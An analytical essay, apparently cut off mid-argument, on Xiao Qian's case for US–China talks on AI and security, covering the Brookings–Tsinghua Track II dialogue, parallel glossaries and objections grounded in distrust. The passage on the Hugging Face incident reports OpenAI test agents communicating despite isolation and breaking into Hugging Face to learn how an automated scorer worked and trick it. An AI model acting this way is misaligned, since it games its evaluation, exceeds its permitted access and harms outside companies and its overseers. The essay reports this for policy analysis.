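# Xiao Qian's case for unofficial US–China talks on AI and security, and the objection that rivalry makes them futile

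## Xiao Qian and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run unofficial talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security between Chinese and American experts. Xiao has taken part from the start and has defended the talks in a series of articles.

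China and the United States compete to build the most capable AI, each suspects the other of seeking a military advantage, and experts who meet in private cannot sign agreements. Xiao thinks this rivalry makes talking more necessary. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, conceded that dialogue will not end the competition and gave it the smaller task of managing risks that both countries share, so that an accident does not grow into a crisis. Skeptics answer that rivals who distrust each other cannot gain from talking, or that governments ignore what unofficial experts say.

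### A scholar at a state university

Tsinghua is a state university, and CISS is close to the Chinese government but not part of it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, chaired the center when the dialogue began. In June 2026 Xiao spoke at a United Nations consultation on military AI in Geneva. She drew on official documents and positions to explain how China understands the key terms, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva* (2026). During the same visit, China's disarmament ambassador briefed her delegation on the government's positions.

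She does criticize Beijing, though mildly. Her September 2026 article made a tactical complaint, that the Chinese government had yet to say publicly what it wanted from renewed official talks on AI and so had let the United States shape much of the agenda. Four months earlier, in an essay that CISS reprinted in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, she had asked Washington for "a shift in mindset" and made no matching demand of Beijing. Her articles are best read as the opinions of a well-placed expert who publishes within limits. An outsider cannot tell whether she agrees with the official line out of conviction or caution, but the views that depart from it are more likely to be her own.

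### Track I and Track II

Track I talks are between serving government officials, such as the US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track II talks are unofficial and involve scholars, former officials and other experts, who cannot commit their governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official on the American team, said Track II is attractive because outside experts have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject, which officials rarely do. The experts can also try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results.

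In practice, the talks have some ties to government. Zhu Qichao, who led the Chinese team in 2021, worked at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. A researcher from the US National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, helped moderate a session in 2024. Xiao and Zhu Rongsheng (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two think tanks also invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. The talks are unofficial in the sense that nothing participants say binds a state, even if they work for one.

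### How the dialogue works

Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) transcribes a public event in January 2025 at which Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, described its origins. He recalled that around 2018, people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. He and his colleagues feared that each country would see the other building military AI, hear nothing about its intentions and build faster, until a misreading led to a conflict that neither wanted. They also thought that useful norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two powers and then spread, so it seemed better to start with two countries than with the whole world.

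The dialogue grew out of a session on AI that CISS hosted in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, a security conference in Beijing. Afterwards, Xiao said, Brookings approached Fu Ying. Fu and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, launched the project, and the first round took place in Beijing on October 23, 2019.

Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, had headed the American delegation for about two years by January 2025. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China center, was project lead before him. Other Americans have included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic. For the Chinese side, Xiao has drawn on a pool of nearly 30 experts, including retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law and scholars of international relations.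 Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so outsiders cannot say exactly who is on the Chinese side.

Private donors have paid for the meetings. The American organizers named two in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*: the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. Forrest has his own aims, and told the January 2025 audience that he wants military AI to do "no harm to citizens". Brookings stressed its independence at the same event.

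After Beijing, the teams moved to third countries. In his 2026 article, Xiao favors such venues for expert exchanges generally, because researchers need to disagree openly without worrying that attending will cause political or regulatory trouble for their employers or make their next trip harder. The second round met in Munich in February 2020, just before the pandemic closed borders. The next three took place by video in October 2020, April 2021 and October 2021, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*. Meserole thought the move online worked because members had already had dinners and side conversations together. By September 2023 they were meeting in person again, in Milan, according to *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (Tsinghua CISS, 2023).

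Xiao and colleagues counted 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, across three US presidential terms. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams kept to two rounds a year even at the lowest point in relations. The dates only roughly support this claim, since just two rounds took place in the 23 months between the fifth and the eighth.

Before the early rounds, each team circulated memos, and Meserole thought the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. He reasons from a problem specific to AI, which is that if each side believes the other does not understand the technology's faults and will therefore deploy it recklessly, each has a reason to skimp on safety to avoid falling behind. A memo showing that the other side's experts know about the same faults removes that reason, but only for people who read and believe it, and the memos came from scholars rather than the officers who buy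 weapons.

The dialogue also used scenarios. Schneider wrote accidents involving AI weapons in which nobody could tell which country was at fault, so that participants discussed the accident instead of defending their own side. When the experts met in person, she sometimes put Chinese and American participants on the same team. The two delegations also took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that the differences between their proposals revealed something about what each feared most. At the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, the experts played through an AI crisis in groups, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

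The topics have changed since 2019. Early rounds dealt mostly with AI in weapons, including how a system identifies targets and whether its use complies with the laws of war. By the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants were discussing AI systems that escape human control and the misuse of AI by non-state groups, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

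### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams worked with little publicity in the first years, which Meserole counted among the reasons they came to trust one another. They presented preliminary findings at a Tsinghua forum in December 2020. Members of both delegations later contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which opens with a paper by Melanie Sisson of Brookings. Their most distinctive publications are the glossaries, in which each team defines the same AI terms in its own way.

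Participants found early on that they were using the same words for different things. Xiao was encouraged by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear-weapon states, which published a common glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. The AI experts chose an easier approach. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published for the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". The American organizers said they did not want a "lowest common denominator", a shared wording vague enough for both sides to accept. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, said the group wanted to learn why the two sides define a term differently, because the reasons show where their perceptions of risk diverge.

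Another argument for parallel glossaries is that the experts had no power to change official usage. Had they agreed on a compromise definition, diplomats would still have used their own ministries' meanings, and the compromise would have matched neither side's usage. However, parallel glossaries leave the differences unresolved. Xiao and Zhu wrote of "consensus on 25 terms", out of the 64 that the Chinese experts had proposed and the 42 that the Americans had proposed. Several of the published definitions differ in substance, so the texts do not support a strong reading of that phrase.

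Brookings (2024) published the first American glossary on August 30, 2024, with a Chinese companion, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for the risks of AI and then each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine terms appeared that March and include "strategic stability", "unintentional escalation" and "catastrophic risk". The Americans define the last as an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable.

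In January 2026 the teams added one term, "loss of control". For the Americans, it means that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to operate according to the objectives people intended. Read literally, the Chinese definition includes an ordinary malfunction that an operator notices and corrects. If the two governments promised to report every "loss of control" to each other, they could therefore expect very different numbers of reports.

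### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The American and Chinese experts differ most in how they define an autonomous weapon, and this difference also matters most for arms control. The American experts used the definition in a Pentagon directive of January 2023. Its only test is whether the weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Chinese experts used a paper that their government submitted to UN arms talks in 2022. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate, and it lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind.

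| | American definition of an autonomous weapon | Chinese definition of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | No further operator action after activation | No human intervention or control during the entire mission |
| Stopping it | Includes weapons that an operator can override | No means of stopping it after activation |
| Lethality | Not a condition | Carries enough force to kill |
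| Targets | No condition on which targets it attacks | Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets |
| Learning | Not a condition | Learns and expands its functions beyond human prediction |

Under the Chinese text, unacceptable systems "should meet, but not be limited to" these characteristics. The most natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, because its own side could not stop it or predict what it would attack.

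A drone that finds and strikes targets by itself, while an operator watches and can call it off, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It cannot be an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because a person can stop it. If negotiators agreed to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" without defining the phrase, the American delegation might think it had won, or conceded, limits on such drones, while the Chinese delegation had accepted a ban that covered almost no existing weapons.

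A second hypothetical weapon, a missile that searches an area for one type of warship, cannot be recalled and does not learn, would fit neither category in the Chinese scheme. An unacceptable system must have all five characteristics, and this missile lacks two. An acceptable system must allow people to intervene at any time, which the missile does not. A negotiator would have to ask which rules apply to it.

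Translation can also cause misunderstanding. The English version of the Chinese glossary calls the third characteristic "irreversibility". An American could take that to mean permanent damage, since the American glossary uses the phrase "reversible effects" to define non-lethal weapons. In the Chinese-language text from Tsinghua CISS, the word means that nobody can terminate the weapon's operation.

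The positions are nearly reversed on "meaningful human control". The Americans adopted a three-part definition from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge that the attack is lawful, and the weapon must be tested and the operators trained to ensure effective control. The Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term, and they understand it as human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike. A commander who studies the area, checks the law and launches the anti-ship missile could meet the American conditions but would fail the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the target before the missile hits it.

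A negotiator cannot be certain from either glossary what the other government means. The American experts state that their definitions are unofficial and that official policy will supersede them. The Chinese experts had less official material to work from. Schneider remarked in January 2025 that Washington had published policies on military AI, while the American side was still waiting for comparable public statements from China. The Chinese working group compiled its definition of "intelligent weapons" from two decades of Chinese scholars' writing.

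## Why Xiao Qian thinks rivals must talk about AI

Xiao has made her case piece by piece, in short articles from 2024 to 2026, and she has changed parts of it along the way. Put together, the pieces come to roughly this argument:

1. Some AI risks cross borders, and neither China nor the United States can manage them alone.
2. When one country's AI system fails and harms the other, the victim may be unable to tell quickly whether it faces an accident or an attack.
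3. The less the two governments trust each other, the more likely they are to assume an attack and retaliate.
4. Their competition and distrust will not end soon.
5. Even rivals who distrust each other can make this mistake less likely by clarifying their terms, comparing notes on failures and keeping a line open for emergencies.

Conclusion: China and the United States should keep talking about AI risks while they compete.

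Premise 1 also gives a reason to talk that is unrelated to misreading, because a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen would threaten both countries. Skeptics dispute premise 5 the most. Xiao's main evidence for it is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements despite their rivalry.

### The security dilemma

Xiao gave the fullest theoretical version of her case in November 2025, in a reply to Sisson, who had proposed a way for the two governments to decide which AI-caused military crises to prevent first. Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: something sets it off, a military system acts, the action has effects, and the harmed state responds. The trigger may be a technical failure, such as an error in the AI model or natural interference with a signal, or a government's deliberate or accidental use of AI that disrupts or destroys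 something. The response can worsen the crisis, because the AI in the retaliating forces can fail too.

Sisson offers three ways to rank these crises. Governments could multiply the probability of each by its seriousness, which is the usual meaning of risk, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, though no one will foresee them all. Or they could start with the systems closest to deployment and revise the list as forecasts go out of date. She does not think any of the three is clearly best. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow who also replied to her, preferred to deal with mature systems first while watching for an immature one that suddenly comes into use.

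Xiao praised the scheme but thought the two countries first had to escape what the American political scientist John Herz, in 1950, called the security dilemma. In this dilemma, states that pursue their own security make others less secure, even if they do not mean to. Xiao finds four elements in Herz's account and looks for each in the competition over AI.

Herz begins with anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or control their behavior. Xiao points out that no binding international treaty governs AI. Herz then turns to suspicion about intentions. Xiao recalls that American policymakers saw Chinese industrial programs such as Made in China 2025 as a challenge to US leadership, while China saw American export controls as an attempt to hold it back. Both parts of the comparison are reasonably sound.

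Her evidence for the third element, competitive self-protection, is thinner. She writes about the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and the spread of protectionism, but says little about what either military is doing with AI. She names several American restrictions on technology but no Chinese military AI program. Qi Haotian of Peking University adds some of the missing evidence in the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, describing Xi Jinping's repeated calls to speed up the "intelligentization" of the armed forces. For the last element, a loss of security on all sides, Xiao cites two publications that found a widespread sense of insecurity. People may feel insecure for many reasons, including those wars, so this does not show that rivalry over AI has made either country less safe.

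Xiao also thinks Sisson touched on the dilemma by noting that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI crisis. The link is weak because Sisson is unsure how often crises will occur, whereas Herz was concerned with what rivals intend. Beijing could not learn what Washington plans to do from better data on AI failures.

Qi raises a more serious problem. He argues that the US–China predicament is worse than a security dilemma because both countries hope AI will shift the military balance in their favor, not just protect what they have. If he is right, reassurance cannot end the competition, since each side would keep building even if it knew the other had no plans to attack. Xiao's case for dialogue can still hold, because it requires only that both governments want to avoid an accidental war, but it would then need much less of Herz's account of the security dilemma than she uses.

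Xiao (2026) uses Herz more loosely in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, crediting him with the idea that countries which stop cooperating out of fear often make everyone less secure. In her earlier summary, the harm came from the steps states take to protect themselves. In the newer version, she assumes that cooperation makes states safer, which is what she has to prove.

The reply to Sisson ends with four proposals. China and the United States should stop treating AI as a zero-sum struggle and compete in a more transparent and predictable way. They should agree on "red lines" around subjects too sensitive for cooperation, resist the urge to keep widening them, and begin with easier subjects such as safety principles. They should work together on making the technology itself safe. Through the United Nations, they should help developing countries build their AI capacity and explore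 an international body to regulate behavior. (Sun, in his own reply, uses "red lines" for military applications that states should put off limits, so the two CISS scholars mean different things by it.)

Xiao's proposals describe a better relationship more than they explain how to get there. Colin Kahl's list in the same publication is more practical. For example, he suggests that the two militaries notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and adopt standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform causes unintended effects.

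### When a failure looks like an attack

In 2026 Xiao began to rely on a narrower and stronger argument. In May she warned in *Beyond the AI Race* that governments may mistake an AI system's failure for another state's intent. Her September article gives examples of what could go wrong: a false warning, a misclassification and an unintended cyber action.

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese electricity operator's computers during a test that has gone wrong. Chinese investigators trace the skilled intrusion to American servers but cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. If an accident and an attack would leave the same traces, officials who examine them have no reason to change what they already believed about American intentions, and where trust is low, they already believed the worst. They also have less time to find out what happened, because automated systems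 act so quickly. China might then retaliate against an American network, and officials in Washington who did not know about the accident would see an unprovoked attack. In Sisson's scheme, the mistake occurs between the effect and the response, when a phone call could still help.

Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, applies the same reasoning to AI-enabled cyber incidents, which she thinks either government could easily misread as escalation. In the June report, her CISS colleague Dong Ting makes a similar point about faked videos. When trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear, and a fake can provoke diplomatic protests before anyone has checked it. Dong wants the two governments to use their existing crisis channels to gain a few hours to verify such videos.

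Xiao thinks that talk of an "AI race" makes all this more likely. It rewards speed, makes it politically risky to share safety information with the other side, and encourages officials to see even defensive steps as offensive. Both this claim and the basic mechanism are plausible. But she offers no case in which one government mistook another's AI failure for an attack (her closest example involved two American companies), so it is hard to say how likely the danger is.

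### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. In her September article, Xiao describes the incident as the reported escape of an OpenAI agent and says that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped end it. She concludes that the incident showed how important international cooperation is when AI fails unexpectedly.

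The attack on Hugging Face was much bigger than Xiao Qian suggests. METR, a group of independent AI evaluators, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) eight days before her article. The report found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test that included many impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

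Xiao also overstates the Chinese model's role. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in with its own AI-assisted monitoring. It then tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. So staff ran the Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on the company's own servers to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis identified which credentials the intruders had touched, which presumably helped to shut them out. But the company contained the attack through ordinary security work, such as closing the vulnerability, rebuilding machines and revoking credentials. Luck may also have played a part. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, a day before Hugging Face cut off access, and the investigators could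 not explain why.

The disclosure also doesn't mention help from anyone in China. Z.ai had released the model's weights, so Hugging Face could use them without asking. Sherman (2026) concludes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models could deprive American companies of tools they need to defend themselves. That lesson fits the facts better. It is a good reason not to cut every tie between the two countries' AI industries, but it does little to show that their governments should hold talks.

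The incident better supports Xiao's warning about misread failures. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it did not know which model was behind the intrusion. It treated the event as an attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI announced only on July 21 that its models were responsible. The intrusion was real and skillful, so Hugging Face was right to call it an attack, but it could not tell from its logs that no person had ordered it. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese investigators would have had to get that information from an American company and then decide whether to believe it.

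### How much trust talks need

Xiao's view of trust has changed, but less than her most quotable sentences suggest. In *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, Xiao (2025) compared dictionary definitions, reduced trust to credibility, predictability and reliability, and found all three lacking. She argued that mutual suspicion had made credibility impossible, the early foreign policy of Trump's second term had made predictability scarce, and AI systems that invent facts were unreliable. She called rebuilding a basic level of trust "the only way out", and in her reply to Sisson that November she still described it as the only viable path.

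By March 2026, Xiao considered it unrealistic to expect "strategic mutual trust" on AI. She now wanted limited, technical cooperation to reduce miscalculation. The two countries could, for instance, exchange information about AI accidents or agree on baseline safety principles for high-risk uses.

The March essay also contrasts Chinese and Western ideas of trust. Xiao writes that Western security specialists tend to think rules, mechanisms and transparency can build trust gradually. In China's diplomatic culture, she writes, trust is more often a condition for cooperation, and working with a deeply distrusted partner on sensitive technology can seem to carry more risk than benefit. This is a broad generalization, and she gives no examples. If it is accurate, it helps explain how talks could stall. American negotiators might propose exchanging test data as a first step toward trust, and Chinese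 negotiators might refuse because they did not yet trust the Americans.

Xiao then argues that AI is changing the Chinese logic, because a system that escapes control can do harm across borders and alliances. She is therefore challenging a Chinese habit of thought as well as American policy.

The November and March positions are mostly compatible, because "basic" trust differs from "strategic" trust. Two governments can count on each other to answer an emergency call without believing that each other's long-term intentions are friendly. Xiao combines the two ideas in *Beyond the AI Race*, asking governments to engage even without trust and hoping that small steps, such as joint exercises on system failures, will in time build enough trust to manage risks.

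Xiao's statements are harder to reconcile on whether trust must come before practical measures. In November, she wrote that any confidence-building measure requires efforts to move beyond the security dilemma by rebuilding trust. In March, she was willing to start with practical measures while distrust remained. The later view is easier to defend, because if the two governments can build trust only by dealing with each other, they cannot wait for trust before they start. But she had already suggested something similar in April 2025, when she wanted exchanges on less sensitive subjects to come first and trust to grow gradually afterward. And in September 2026, she still expected progress in official talks to depend on a minimum of mutual confidence. She seems to have come to think that less trust is necessary, but that some still is.

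### Her agenda for official talks

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new official dialogue on AI, and Xiao's September article proposes an agenda for it. The article appeared in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, according to an editor's note on the Chinese translation, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). Xiao sorts the agenda's subjects into three classes of risk taken from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

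Xiao puts misuse by non-state actors first because she sees it as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The governments could work together against AI-enabled fraud and make their systems for labeling AI-generated content compatible. This priority suits Washington, as Semafor reported in May that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to focus on keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Focusing on non-state actors also spares both governments some embarrassment, because it leaves out misuse by states. When Xiao summarized the same report in 2025, she called this class "malicious use", which would include misuse by states.

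Her detailed proposals also cover state behavior. She suggests that the two countries identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Criminals would ignore such lists, so the lists make more sense as promises between governments.

Xiao wants a joint technical working group on malfunctions of advanced AI. It would meet regularly to compare how each country tests its models, what it expects before release and how it reports incidents. Her call for safe places where experts can meet, in person or online, also addresses malfunctions. The last class is systemic risks, such as harm to children and job losses. She thinks the governments could show goodwill most easily on these subjects because they are the least politically sensitive, though they also have the least to do with preventing a crisis.

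Her most practical proposal is to set up emergency contact points between the relevant agencies for major AI incidents, unexpected behavior by advanced models and warnings about vulnerabilities. These could later grow into a fuller crisis channel. The governments soon moved in this direction. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) was advertising a discussion of how they were setting up an official dialogue and an emergency incident channel. The timing alone does not show that Xiao influenced them.

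Military AI, the subject of Xiao's reply to Sisson, has no heading of its own in the September agenda. But in May she was still calling for confidence-building measures on military AI, and she hosted a podcast, CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), that covered the risks of putting AI into early warning and command systems. A likely explanation is that she expects officials to start with civilian AI while experts keep working on military AI. In 2024, Xiao and Zhu predicted that officials would find civilian AI easier to discuss, and argued that Track II talks on military AI remained necessary.

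Xiao's colleagues in the June 2026 report are cautious in different ways. Sun advises the two governments against rushing into substantive military talks, because nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness and compliance is hard to check. He would rather build on principles the governments already share, above all human control of nuclear weapons, and let Track II experts explore whether to extend that principle to other strategic weapons.

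Qi wants military AI to become a core subject of security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. But he would use a crisis channel only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it and whether it is spreading. The two sides would exchange a few facts, such as the time, the affected sector and the steps taken to contain the problem, and leave blame for later. This approach suits the danger Xiao describes, which comes from not knowing what has happened. It is also more precise than her proposal, since she specifies who should be in contact but not what they should tell each other.

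Most of what Xiao requests would have to come from Washington. She formally asks both countries to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks, and to tone down rhetoric that treats every AI development as a matter of rivalry, but the sanctions she has in mind are American. Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies amid accusations that they had copied the capabilities of US models. Her request on sanctions is modest, since it concerns their timing and would leave existing export controls in place. But an American official might object that China could delay new restrictions by keeping a meeting on the calendar.

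Xiao is gentler with Beijing. She notes that the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in it, and she counts this among the tit-for-tat actions that could undermine the talks. She also directly criticizes Beijing's silence about its aims. Her own agenda partly makes up for that silence, but she wrote it as a scholar, so Washington cannot learn from it what the Chinese government would accept.

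## The objection that distrust defeats any dialogue

Critics of official AI talks argue that a government can benefit from them without caring about AI risk. It can use a meeting on safety to demand relief from export controls, win credit abroad for acting responsibly, and walk out when it wants to punish the other side for something unrelated. Nobody can check whether it keeps its promises. If so, talks between distrustful rivals do harm, because only the side that takes them seriously gives something up.

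Americans make most of these arguments about China. Many Chinese analysts, in turn, suspect that Washington raises safety concerns to slow China down. Few critics accept every part of the objection, and several want the talks to go ahead.

### Geneva and the leverage problem

The two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, gives a similar account. (Mythos is an Anthropic model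 unusually good at finding security flaws in software.) That account adds that the Americans raised China's own possible misuse of AI, so both delegations seem to have arrived with complaints.

Ryan Hass blames poor preparation. On a Brookings podcast he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had come with different expectations of the agenda. He wants diplomats to align those expectations before the next delegations meet. This is sensible advice, but it does not fully answer the critics. Better preparation would have exposed the mismatch earlier, but it would have removed it only if Beijing was willing to discuss safety without getting anything on chips.

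China's habit of suspending talks is harder to answer. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that Beijing broke off climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The climate talks are the most awkward case for Xiao. She argues that AI crosses borders and that neither country can manage it alone. The same is true of climate change, yet Beijing still broke off those talks over Taiwan.

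Kimmel also writes that when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for such crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call.

Kimmel still favors talks, but only on a few subjects. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six experts involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The experts were more hopeful than the former negotiators about almost every topic. Kimmel drew most participants from his own contacts, so the results are only suggestive.

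### Whether Beijing means it

Some critics think that Chinese officials talk about AI safety mainly for show. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) come close to this view in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, where they allow in passing that Chinese engagement on AI governance in general may have been "more performative than substantive". Their main concern is that Chinese rules will spread abroad and favor Chinese companies, and they want Washington to help write international rules instead of staying away.

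They also argue that Beijing has understood the safety of AI models primarily as the security of the regime. Under a Chinese standard, for example, developers are to sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. In practice, this keeps out material that the Communist Party finds inconvenient. "Safety" may therefore be another word that the two sides use differently.

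Singer thinks the concern has become more genuine since 2024. He points to Shanghai AI Lab, which has built its own tests for extreme risks and got results that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, described as similar to his company's. Spending on tests is better evidence of concern than a speech, though we can't infer from a laboratory's work what the negotiators want.

An incident channel requires less sincerity than joint research does. A party that cares only about staying in power still has good reason to fear an AI agent loose in its electricity grid, or a war that starts by mistake. On the Brookings podcast, David Edelman similarly described the unofficial dialogue as based on "mutual interest" rather than trust. The 2022 suspension shows that other interests can override a mutual one, but a mutual interest can at least get both sides to talk.

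Some former US officials would talk even to an insincere partner, because Washington learns from it. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said talks offer a view of where China is going with AI and what has failed there. She asked why the United States would cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a hawk in Washington, but it would also confirm the suspicion of many people in Beijing that the talks are meant to find and exploit Chinese weaknesses.

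### Chinese suspicion of American motives

Before the talks resumed, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column by Catherine Thorbecke in Jewish World Review. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese observers see a pattern in which Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. Some of them also ask why the United States does not regulate its own companies first if it is so worried about them.

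Geopolitechs gives a reason to take the suspicion seriously. If Washington made American labs submit their strongest models for review before release, Chinese labs would catch up faster, so Washington would want China to adopt similar checks. An American official who feared an accident might therefore make the same proposal as one who only wanted to protect the US lead, and Beijing could not tell the official's motive from the proposal.

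Chinese analysts also doubt that American promises will last. Congress or a later president could drop an agreement, and might cite China's concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply. Another worry is that a two-power arrangement would be hard to reconcile with China's support for governing AI through the United Nations and its claim to speak for developing countries.

### Nothing to count

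*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street shortly before the May 2026 summit, makes the argument about verification and advises talking to China but signing nothing. It relies on two precedents. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited the tonnage of their battleships, but Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

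R Street thinks limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on navies, because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research program that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it.

Only the Soviet precedent is about verification, and it fits AI better than the naval treaty does. Battleships were easy to count and Japan left the treaty openly, so that case shows that formal limits can fail even when everyone can see who is complying. Some proposals for AI would have governments declare their computing power, which is easier to count than capability. But Kimmel expects Beijing to see such a deal as covert containment, and thinks China is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires.

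Inspection would face the same problem. Geopolitechs explains that checking an advanced model thoroughly could require access to its training data, code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Without that access, each government would mostly have to rely on the other's claims. But Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations would become a way to spy on Chinese companies.

This is a strong argument against a treaty to limit AI, but Xiao does not propose one. R Street also supports voluntary norms and crisis channels, and praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them avoid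 accidental escalation. Such measures would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no verification or enforcement. A state would therefore gain much less by cheating on them than by cheating on an arms treaty.

The objection is stronger against voluntary promises about conduct. At a 2015 summit, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the cyber theft of business secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities that Xiao suggests could fail in the same way.

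### What a rival's word is worth

A phone line needs no inspectors, but the caller still has to believe the person who answers. A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers, helps show when that is possible.

Suppose an AI agent from country B disables a port's computers in country A. Officials in A think an attack and an accident are equally likely. They call officials in B, who say it was an accident.

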